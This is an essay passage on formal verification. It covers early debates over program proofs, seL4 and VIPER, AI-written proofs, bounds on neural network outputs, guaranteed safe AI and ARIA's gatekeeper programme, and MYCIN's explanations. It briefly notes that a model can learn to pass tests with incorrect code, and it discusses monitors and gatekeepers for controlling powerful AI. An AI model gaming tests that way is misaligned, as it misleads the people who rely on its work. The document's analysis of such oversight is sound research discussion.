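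McCarthy wanted AI programs to reason in logic about the world, and around 1960 he also proposed that programmers stop debugging and write proofs for a computer to check. Both plans called for machines that could handle proofs, and one such machine, Newell and Simon's Logic Theory Machine, already existed. Its first theorem was that a proposition which implies its own negation is false. American Scientist's 2002 review of *Mechanizing Proof*, a book by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, dates that proof to 1956.

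AI researchers and software verifiers responded differently when the search for a proof became too large. A theorem prover that tries every rule at every step faces the same combinatorial explosion as a planner. Many AI researchers turned to rules of thumb and expert knowledge, and accepted programs that were usually right. Verifiers needed proofs that were always right, so they had people supply the ideas and used the machine mainly to check them. Robin Milner built an early checker of this kind, LCF, at McCarthy's Stanford laboratory in the early 1970s, and Isabelle descends from it. Verifiers also chose problems that could be specified exactly, unlike face recognition.

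### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that a written proof is only the start of a mathematician's confidence in a theorem. That confidence grows as colleagues read the proof, explain it to students, find other proofs and use the result in their own work. Without that scrutiny, errors survive. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

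They argued that proofs about programs would never get this treatment because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He can only take the result on faith. They thought even this was too hopeful, since any real program has faults and so would never pass.

The paper delighted many working programmers. But Edsger Dijkstra, who had campaigned for program proof, called it "A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages", according to *The Proof of Correctness Wars*, a short history of the dispute. Leslie Lamport replied in one of the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, from November 1979, that he didn't believe the correctness of a theorem should be "decided by a general election".

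A better reply is that a machine can check the proofs. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, revive a comparison from 1979 with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Nobody reads a compiler's output, because people have come to trust the compiler. They can come to trust a proof checker in the same way, since specialists study its small core and it is used on thousands of proofs. The checker then gets the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues wanted, so people don't have to scrutinize each proof.

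Mathematicians have also run into proofs too long for people to check. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the densest way to stack spheres and could not check it completely, so Hales started a project to check it by machine. De Millo and colleagues thought that a fully formal proof of a serious theorem would be impossibly long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote a formal proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, compared with 129 pages for Andrew Wiles's original, and Lean checked every line.

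They were right that mathematicians want insight from a proof as well as certainty, but the bank doesn't need insight from its access-control proof. Their prediction that real programs would never be formally verified was wrong. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a machine-checked proof, among the successes of 2005.

### The model and the machine

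In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof, however carefully checked, can guarantee what a computer will do. His *Program verification* distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove theorems about, from running programs, which are physical causes that we can know only through experience. Ten advocates of verification called him "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous".

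Later replies were calmer. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, notes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If every possible behaviour satisfies the specification, the proof takes one step, so verification cannot be impossible in principle. This refutes the sweeping version of Fetzer's claim, but the theorem has no practical use. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the practical answer that every proof rests on assumptions, and that engineers must deal with each one, but not necessarily by proof.

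Two projects from 2026 show how engineers can do this. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker that runs inside the Linux operating system and was proved sound. The checker was then fuzzed, or tested on deliberately altered inputs, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory in 64 million trials. Fuzzing found five bugs in an unverified checker for the same job. *Keel* states that "Fuzzing cannot add to a proof, but it tests what the proof trusts", which here means a real compiler and real memory. By the 3/n rule, 64 million clean trials put the failure rate below about one in 21 million for inputs of that kind.

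The other project is a proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the proof's mathematical model of the processor. As Fetzer had warned, a theorem based on the faulty model could have been valid and still false of a real chip. But the researchers found the fault during the verification, and their correction was then available to anyone else who used the model.

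Fetzer was right that a proof covers only the abstract program and not the machine running it, but an engineer's calculations for a bridge have the same limit. In both cases the mathematics reduces what has to be tested. The bank no longer has to try a trillion pairs of account numbers. It only has to make sure that its computer runs three lines in order without interference.

### VIPER and two meanings of proof

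The argument took on financial stakes when a company tried to sell a product as proved correct. VIPER was a microprocessor that a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for systems whose failure could kill people. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) calls it the first commercially available microprocessor whose designers claimed a proof of correctness.

The designers described the chip at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates, and the plan was to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. Avra Cohn at Cambridge University used a proof assistant to prove that the second level implemented the first, and she completed part of the proof for the third. For the lowest level, the laboratory relied on simulation and informal argument. Two American specialists who reviewed the work in 1990 called it a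 "partial verification". Cohn had warned against reading too much into the word "proof".

Charter Technologies, a small firm that had bought rights to exploit VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991. The chip had not caused an accident, but Charter alleged that the ministry had misrepresented the proof. The ministry contested the claim, and Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on what "proved" means in a contract.

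MacKenzie found that the two sides meant different things by proof. One side meant a chain of formulas, each following from earlier ones by explicit rules, which a machine could check. The other meant an argument that convinces competent specialists, as in ordinary mathematics. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, objected that if only the formal kind counted, most of mathematics would be unproved. In *Mechanizing Proof*, MacKenzie presents both views without choosing between them.

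A buyer can't be as neutral as a historian. Both kinds of proof can be good evidence, but they fail in different ways, so Charter needed to know which links in the chain relied on which kind. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people still mean many different things by "formally verified", and that software with that label can still have bugs.

### seL4 and the helicopter

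The strongest early formal evidence came from seL4, a microkernel, the small central program of an operating system that controls what every other program may access. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some short pieces of low-level code were correct.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. That is about half a working day per line, and each line of code needed about 23 lines of proof. Some of this work goes into details that programmers hardly notice. The instruction x = y + 1 appears to change only x, but if both names refer to the same place in memory, it changes y as well, and the proof has to rule that out every time it matters. Kleppmann argues that for most software, the proof would have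 cost more than the bugs. He adds that the developers who would pay for the proof are often not the people who suffer from the bugs.

Between 2012 and 2017, the US military research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), in which engineers used verified parts to rebuild critical software on drones and other vehicles. One of these, Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, had a mission computer that ran on seL4. In 2015 DARPA gave professional hackers six weeks to attack it and let them start from inside one section of the computer. The hackers could not break out of that section or disrupt the flight.

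Six weeks without a break-in would be modest evidence on its own, as any clean test would be. Here it added to a theorem about how seL4 separates programs, by testing the assumptions that the theorem left open. The engineers did not need to verify everything on board, because they put the ordinary software in a section from which it could not reach the controls, much as the bank's access control confines the chatbot.

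### Language models as proof writers

If a language model invents a false step in a proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, whereas an invented fact can mislead a reader. Models are also good at guessing a promising next step, where the early theorem provers failed, and they can keep working through tedious proofs. Demand for proofs has grown as well. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points out that AI agents now write programs that their users don't understand, so users need some other reason to trust those programs.

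The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of reusable code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the size of the proofs.

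| Software | Size | Lines of proof | Who wrote the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | People, in 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | AI agents |
| 123 libraries (2026) | 239 entry points | About 180 million | Claude, in a few weeks |

The agents wrote about 240 lines of proof for each line of xv6, ten times the ratio for seL4. That would have been too much work for a human team, but length matters little when a machine both writes and checks the proof. Trained networks have made it easier to produce a kind of evidence once associated with symbolic AI. They still depend on symbolic methods, because the checker that makes their output trustworthy is a purely symbolic program.

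The proofs in the table are not equally demanding. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything in a detailed specification, whereas the theorems about the 123 libraries concern one kind of failure. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had fuzz tests for these libraries. Each test sends altered inputs through an entry point and checks for a crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not test them all. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that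 fuzzing had missed.

The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, so it doesn't cover the interference that could defeat the bank's three lines. It also assumes a fixed amount of memory, a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, while most servers use x86 chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first proof about a complete Linux program for x86, which specialists and AI models produced together. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem is about the repaired version, so the guarantee doesn't cover the original.

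More importantly, a program can exit normally with the wrong answer. If the bank's access control gave every customer a neighbour's balance and never crashed, it would satisfy a theorem of this kind. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to prove that parts of the C code in liblzma, a widely used compression library, handle memory safely. In 2024 an engineer had found a back door hidden in the same library. The malicious code was added during compilation, so a proof about the C source would not have covered it. It also didn't depend on a memory error, so a proof of memory safety for the compiled library would not have exposed it.

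### The specification as the weak point

The bank's specification omits the requirement that customers get their own balance when they ask for it. Without its second and third lines, the program would refuse every request and still meet the postcondition, which allows "refused" as an answer. A checker cannot detect the omission, because the proof is correct.

Critics saw this problem in 1979. De Millo and colleagues argued that what people want from a program is informal, so the step from there to a formal specification must be informal too. In one of the letters that followed, Richard Hill, who worked in commercial software, wrote that users quickly find errors made in that step, but that fixing them often means rewriting the system. He cited a survey in which organisations spent 48 per cent of their staff hours on maintaining and improving software, and 17 per cent of those hours on debugging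 and emergency fixes. Errors that a proof might have prevented therefore took up at most about 8 per cent of staff time. Hours are a poor measure for the bank, where one bug in the access control could expose every account, but Hill was right that proof does not catch errors in the specification.

A second objection from De Millo and colleagues has become more pressing now that proofs are easier to produce. They argued that a proof has value only if the specification and the program originate independently. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool reported that a model had translated some of the company's code into formal languages, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome the result as bug-finding but deny that it establishes whether the code is correct. A model that derives the specification from the program may copy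 the program's mistakes into it. If a programmer had left out the bank's comparison of account numbers, the resulting specification might permit any customer to see any balance, and the proof would still succeed.

The safest practice so far is for people to control the statements and leave the proofs to the machine. Shlyakhtun and colleagues did this across 1,595 agent sessions on one component. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) went further. It covers the part of the Rust compiler that rejects programs liable to misuse memory. The researchers wrote every definition, theorem statement and proof outline themselves, then used AI tools to fill in the steps of a paper proof of about 100 pages. GPT-6 Astra generated the formal version.

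Another approach is to borrow a specification that many people have already used. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. But Python's usual interpreter is ordinary software, so the formal description might be wrong, and the developers had to check it with a behavioural test. The new interpreter agreed with the usual one on 99.95 per cent of 1.7 million random programs, and the exceptions were known edge cases.

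Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes that people write one specification for a whole type of task, such as translating proofs from Rocq to Lean, and reuse it for every example. This saves a lot of work when something that already exists determines the right answer. It helps less with a new product, whose users don't yet know what they want.

Some requirements are hard to express even when everyone agrees on them. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains that the specification language TLA+ describes a system as a set of possible runs and can require that something holds now, next, always or eventually within a run. Secrecy is harder to express because it requires comparing runs: if two runs differ only in a neighbour's balance, the customer should observe no difference between them. A program could meet the bank's postcondition and still leak information by taking longer to refuse when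 the neighbour is overdrawn.

Kleppmann expects writing specifications to become the main difficulty, but thinks it is far quicker than writing proofs. He is surely right about the access control. Its specification is two sentences long, and the bank's lawyers and programmers can read it together and spot that it permits a program that always refuses. They would have much more trouble with the chatbot, because the bank also wants it never to mislead a customer about a loan, and nobody has written a postcondition for that.

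## Formal proofs about neural networks and AI systems

Even with a postcondition, the bank's chatbot would be hard to prove correct. The access control proof follows three lines of code, each of which a programmer wrote for a reason. A neural network's code is also short, because it mostly repeats multiplication, addition and a simple nonlinear function, but what the network does depends on its weights, which training produced without stated reasons. Researchers can still prove theorems about networks of modest size, mostly that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. A more ambitious proposal, guaranteed safe AI, would check a network's outputs against a mathematical model of the world instead of proving anything about the network itself.

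### Bounding a network's output

Most verification tools take a range of inputs and calculate a range that must contain every output. Suppose a network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. Two identical units each output x, and a final unit subtracts one from the other, so the network always outputs 0.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, records only the lowest and highest values that each unit can take. Here both units range from 0 to 1, so the method gives their difference a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, even though the output is always 0.

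This bound is sound, because the true output always lies inside it. If the specification requires an output below 2, the bound proves that the network complies. But the bound is also loose, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though it does. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units receive the same x, so it allows one to output 1 while the other outputs 0. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose ranges of the previous layer, so the looseness builds up.

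One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, as it does for the other half of the range. A hundred pieces narrow the bound to ±0.01. But with five inputs, cutting each range into a hundred pieces produces ten billion combinations to check, and even a small photograph gives a network thousands of inputs.

Another remedy is to carry formulas forward instead of ranges. The two units become "x" and "x", and subtracting them gives exactly 0. This works as long as each unit's output follows a straight line, but most units in these networks have a bend: they output their total if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Let x now run from −1 to 1, so that both units bend in the middle. The leading tools trap the bent graph between two straight lines. The line (x + 1)/2 never falls below it, and the line x/2 never rises above it.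 The difference between the units is therefore at most

(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2,

and by the same argument at least −1/2. That is half as wide as the interval bound, and still not 0.

To get the exact answer, the tool has to treat the two sides of the bend separately. If x is negative, both units output 0, and otherwise both output x, so the difference is always 0. Two cases are enough here because both units bend at the same point, but in general every unit that might fall on either side of its bend doubles the number of cases. Thirty such units make about a billion cases, and 300 make more than 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore calculate a loose bound first and split into cases only where that bound is too loose to prove the property.

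No known method makes neural network verification fast in the worst case, and a set of test problems from the annual competition for verification tools shows why. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for up to 100 variables satisfies a list of conditions. The network's first output reaches 1 if the conditions hold, and its second output turns positive if any input is something other than 0 or 1. The puzzle has no solution if a verifier can prove that every input that gives a first output of at least 1 also gives a positive second output. An exact verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and no known method is. Four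 tools nevertheless solved all 100 of Manino's problems, so a hard worst case need not rule out verification in the cases that people care about.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The competition gives every tool the same problems, a time limit and hardware of equal cost. A correct answer, which is either a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong one costs 150. Researchers who offer proofs thus rank their tools much as DARPA ranked speech recognisers. In 2026 thirteen tools took part, and the problems covered 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five sets of problems give an idea of the range:

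| System | Weights and other parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice to pilots obeys ten written rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone settles into stable flight | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Filter for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | Rewording a question keeps its label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Altering pixels keeps the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
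| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Altering pixels keeps the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The collision-avoidance problems once took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The large classifier has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems alter just one pixel. Transformers are harder because attention involves more complicated curves than a simple bend. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and label only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly, yet the winning tool left more than a third of their problems unsolved. Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result is hard to trust. The designers had removed the pictures for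 which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

No formula describes what a bird looks like, so the specification in the image problems starts from a photograph that a person has labelled and requires the network to keep that label under small changes. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value can change by up to 2, there are as many as 5³⁰⁷² altered pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits. A single proof covers all of them, but only for that photograph.

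Even when researchers train a network with such proofs in mind, a verifier may leave some cases unfinished. One such network labelled 83.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label survived small changes to the picture for 66.0 per cent. It ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent. For a wider version of the network, the figures were 85.4, 60.3 and 14.3 per cent. If every unfinished case had ended in a proof, the wider network would have had the higher proven share, at 74.6 per cent against 72.6. Its weaker guarantee may therefore reflect the limits of the proof rather than a more fragile network, as with the number-picking networks of Gross and colleagues.

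The question filter comes closest to the bank's chatbot. EU law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, so a developer needs to recognise the question however the user words it. The benchmark contains such questions, along with requests for medical advice, and generated rewordings of each. A language model turned every wording into 30 numbers, and each question's box is the smallest one that contains the numbers for all its wordings. The verifiers had to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the right label, which was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of those failures may be harmless, since a box contains points that no sentence produces. The proofs for the other 418 boxes don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a customer's wording may land outside the box, where the theorem doesn't apply.

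Unlike Lean, most of these verifiers output a result without a checkable proof. The competition's organisers seldom know the right answer, and they count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The winner's only wrong answer came on problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which finished second, had no wrong answers, although two researchers had built it in about two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

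Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every number. A proven bound still holds if its margin is larger than the rounding error, and one of the competing tools, PyRAT, can account for rounding. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, therefore goes too far when he argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this assumption makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant". His claim about size is better supported. He considers a language model with a few billion parameters very small, yet far too large for any useful verification, and verification tools have struggled with transformers of only 70,000 parameters.

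### From outputs to outcomes

The drone controller in the table differs from the other examples because its specification is about something that happens in the world. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the drone, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller makes that number fall at every step, the drone must settle. For example, suppose each step halves the drone's tilt x, and the function is V = x². The next value is (x/2)² = V/4, so V falls from any starting tilt except zero, where the drone is already level.

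To calculate the next state, the verifier needs a model of how the drone responds to its controller. The benchmark's designers supplied one by training a small network to imitate a drone moving in two dimensions. The theorem is therefore about this network, and it applies to a real drone only to the extent that the network imitates that drone accurately.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending this pattern to powerful AI. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, in the model's terms. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system satisfies the specification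 if the model is right.

Suppose an AI system decides each morning how much cash to send to a bank's branches. The specification is that no branch runs out before the next delivery. The world model is that customers never withdraw more than £80,000 from a branch in a day. The verifier approves a plan only if every branch starts the day with at least £80,000, and the proof consists of subtracting £80,000 from each branch's starting cash. Like interval arithmetic, this world model gives a sound but loose bound rather than a prediction, so the bank holds cash that it seldom needs.

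The verifier in this example checks each plan without using the AI system's weights, so the planner can be as large and as hard to interpret as the bank likes. This is the proposal's main advantage over proofs about networks, and Dalrymple and colleagues defend it with a comparison to chess. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays well, so a checker built only from the rules can reject illegal moves by a player far too complex for it to analyze.

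They grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

- World models run from level 0, where the assumptions stay implicit in the training data, through models that experts have fully audited, to models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. At level 5 there is no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.
- Specifications run from none at all, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete statement of everything people want, at level 7.
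- Verifiers run from no guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read, at level 10. Ordinary tests sit near the bottom. At level 8 the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked, and at level 9 it gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A system could therefore qualify with a small but known probability of failure, so "guaranteed safe" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The paper's definition also allows estimates that approach the right answer as the computer runs for longer. Such an estimate is weak support for a safety claim unless we also know how close it is to the right answer so far.

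A developer may mix the levels, for example by modelling a sensor exactly and the people nearby only roughly. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. They admit that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would be very hard to write. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but applying it would require finding out what the chatbot believes.

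### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

A limit on cash withdrawals is easy to state, but critics doubt that anyone can write a comparable model for the most serious dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for example, an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. The critics reply that the verifier would need something like a simulation of the whole body, and measurements of that body to start from, to predict what a new virus would do to a person. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says that a similar proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

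The critics also point to current engineering practice. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to look for bugs in the landing software, but they did not try to prove that the rover would land safely. And even with a proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would still have to wonder whether the physical machine matched the one described in the proof.

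Advocates answer that a model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. A screening system could reject every sequence that codes for a protein that might help a virus enter a human cell, without having to predict an illness. It would then turn away some useful gene therapies, just as a loose bound rejects some networks that are in fact fine. This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, but the screener would still need reliable limits on how thousands of proteins interact, which advocates concede is beyond present methods. Proving that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues also propose, requires much less knowledge of biology.

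The paper has its own replies to the charge that the world is too complex. To begin with, the guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the £80,000 limit fails on at most one day in a thousand. The guarantee for a week is then 0.999⁷, or 99.3 per cent, but for a year it is only 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69 per cent. This is why advocates favour short guarantees that the system must keep renewing. The value of ε can't be derived from a theorem, so it has to come from other evidence. By the rule for clean trials, a bank would need about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years, to show from its records that the limit fails on at most one day in a thousand. It would also have to assume that the future resembles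 those years.

A bolder reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. That may be true, but a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the verifier approves, whereas such a system can succeed with a single plan that usually works. The AI system's model might also consist of weights that nobody can audit.

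Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. A guaranteed safe system could still fail because its assumptions were false, but the same is true of bridges and behavioural tests, so this is not an objection to guaranteed safety in particular. Their argument does not show that people can state the assumptions precisely enough to prove anything useful.

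Hatfield-Dodds criticizes this step. He likes formal verification and wants it among the methods used, but says of the three-part scheme that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because the developer must now convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather the same people listed the dangers and argued directly about whether each is real. He also does not accept verified software as a substitute for work on the safety of general systems, because he expects machine learning to keep outperforming it at the tasks machine learning does best.

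He is right that the difficulty moves, but whether that helps depends on where it moves. In the cash example, it moves from billions of weights to one sentence about withdrawals. Any branch manager can dispute that sentence, and a regulator can demand a higher figure in it. The bank can also keep the sentence when it replaces the AI system, whereas it would have to repeat behavioural tests. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasize both advantages. The bank is no better off with the chatbot, where the difficulty moves from the weights to the customers' minds and finances.

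The two sides also disagree about monitoring. Advocates would watch a running system for signs that the model is wrong and hand control to a simpler backup if they appear. The guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition, so a monitor is useful even when the guarantee is real, though some sceptics say it would then be unnecessary. For example, if withdrawals at a branch reach £70,000 by noon, the bank can send a van with more cash before the assumption fails.

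A more damaging complaint is that advocates use closed, well-understood systems to argue that the method can work, but dangerous general-purpose AI to argue that it matters. Advocates largely accept the limit on scope. They agree that chatbots are a poor fit and name electricity grids and supply chains as better ones. They argue that many narrow guarantees would still make society safer overall, because secure infrastructure would leave it with less to fear from any AI system, including unverified ones.

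### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public programme on these ideas has moved towards that last argument. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, began it in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's funding page, gives its budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI's outputs should reach the world only after a "gatekeeper" system has verified them.

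ARIA set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that a general-purpose gatekeeper would need. It offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before those proposals were due, it cancelled the funding track.

Dalrymple explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, were consistent with this. He now thought that commercial models would soon acquire many of the abilities the track was meant to develop, which made a dedicated team much less useful. He told colleagues that he would probably select no team at all. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and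 they did. In its introduction to the interview, ARIA wrote that its conviction in the programme's vision had not changed.

In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. In it she moves the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, again citing the speed of AI progress. She also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely", and that the programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient.

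ARIA's first reason for cancelling the track was that an ingredient became available sooner than expected, and its second was a judgement about what governments and companies will agree to in time. Neither reason shows that gatekeepers don't work. The decision also isn't evidence that the general-purpose workflow would have succeeded, because ARIA cancelled the track before anyone had built it. The second reason does weaken the original plan as a way to control the most powerful systems, since a gatekeeper protects nobody from a developer who declines to use one, but the same would be true of any burdensome precaution.

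In the new programme, AI systems mainly write models and proofs. Ammann wants tools that let many of them search for proofs in parallel while a small, trusted program checks the results. For physical systems with neural controllers, she favours certificates such as the drone's Lyapunov function, which are hard to find but much easier to check. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the tools in training too, because a model can learn to pass a set of tests with incorrect code, which is much harder to get past a proof checker that requires correctness in every case.

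Ammann also expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. This is close to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, and in response the programme funds ways to help people examine both, such as showing them surprising cases that a draft specification would allow. She leaves open how much AI systems can help with this if people cannot fully rely on them, and how a regulator could be sure that a proof applies to the system it is examining.

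The first applications are in cybersecurity, because a program's behaviour is easier to model than a virus's or a customer's. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Their connections once ran over dedicated wires but now often cross the internet. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. A separate team will then attack each system and may find an assumption that doesn't hold.

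## Inspection of a model's internals

Proofs about AI systems require stated assumptions, and nobody knows enough about how a large network works to state many. Researchers can also study the network's workings directly. The demand that a program show its reasons is older than deep learning. In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems thought doctors would ignore advice from a program that couldn't explain itself. They could meet the demand fairly easily because people had written every rule the program used. With a trained network, researchers have to work out what the parts do and then find a way to check their conclusions.

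### How MYCIN explained its questions

MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions identified one and checked their conditions. Each condition it could not yet settle became a new goal, and when it needed a fact only the doctor had, it printed a question.

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY instead of answering a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displayed Rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions, on the organism's reaction to a stain, its shape and its need for oxygen, already held. If it was also true that the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", rated 0.8,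 that the organism belonged to a particular family of gut bacteria. A second WHY displayed the rule that would use the family to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW with the number of a condition to see how MYCIN had established it. MYCIN cited Rule 27 for the need for oxygen. For the stain, it printed "You said so", with the number of the question.

MYCIN's programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, including newly added ones. During a consultation it also recorded each goal, the rules it tried and the condition on which a rule failed. Users could move up this record with the command WHY and down it with HOW. The explanations therefore came from the rules that produced the advice, and MYCIN could not cite a rule it had not used. Researchers now call such explanations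 faithful, and have found them hard to get from neural networks.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules and found that a faithful explanation of the program's reasoning could omit the medical reason for a rule. MYCIN answered WHY only by identifying the rule that needed a given fact. One rule was: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but neither fact was in the program. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey adds that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or took so long to give a reason that they clearly weren't recalling one.

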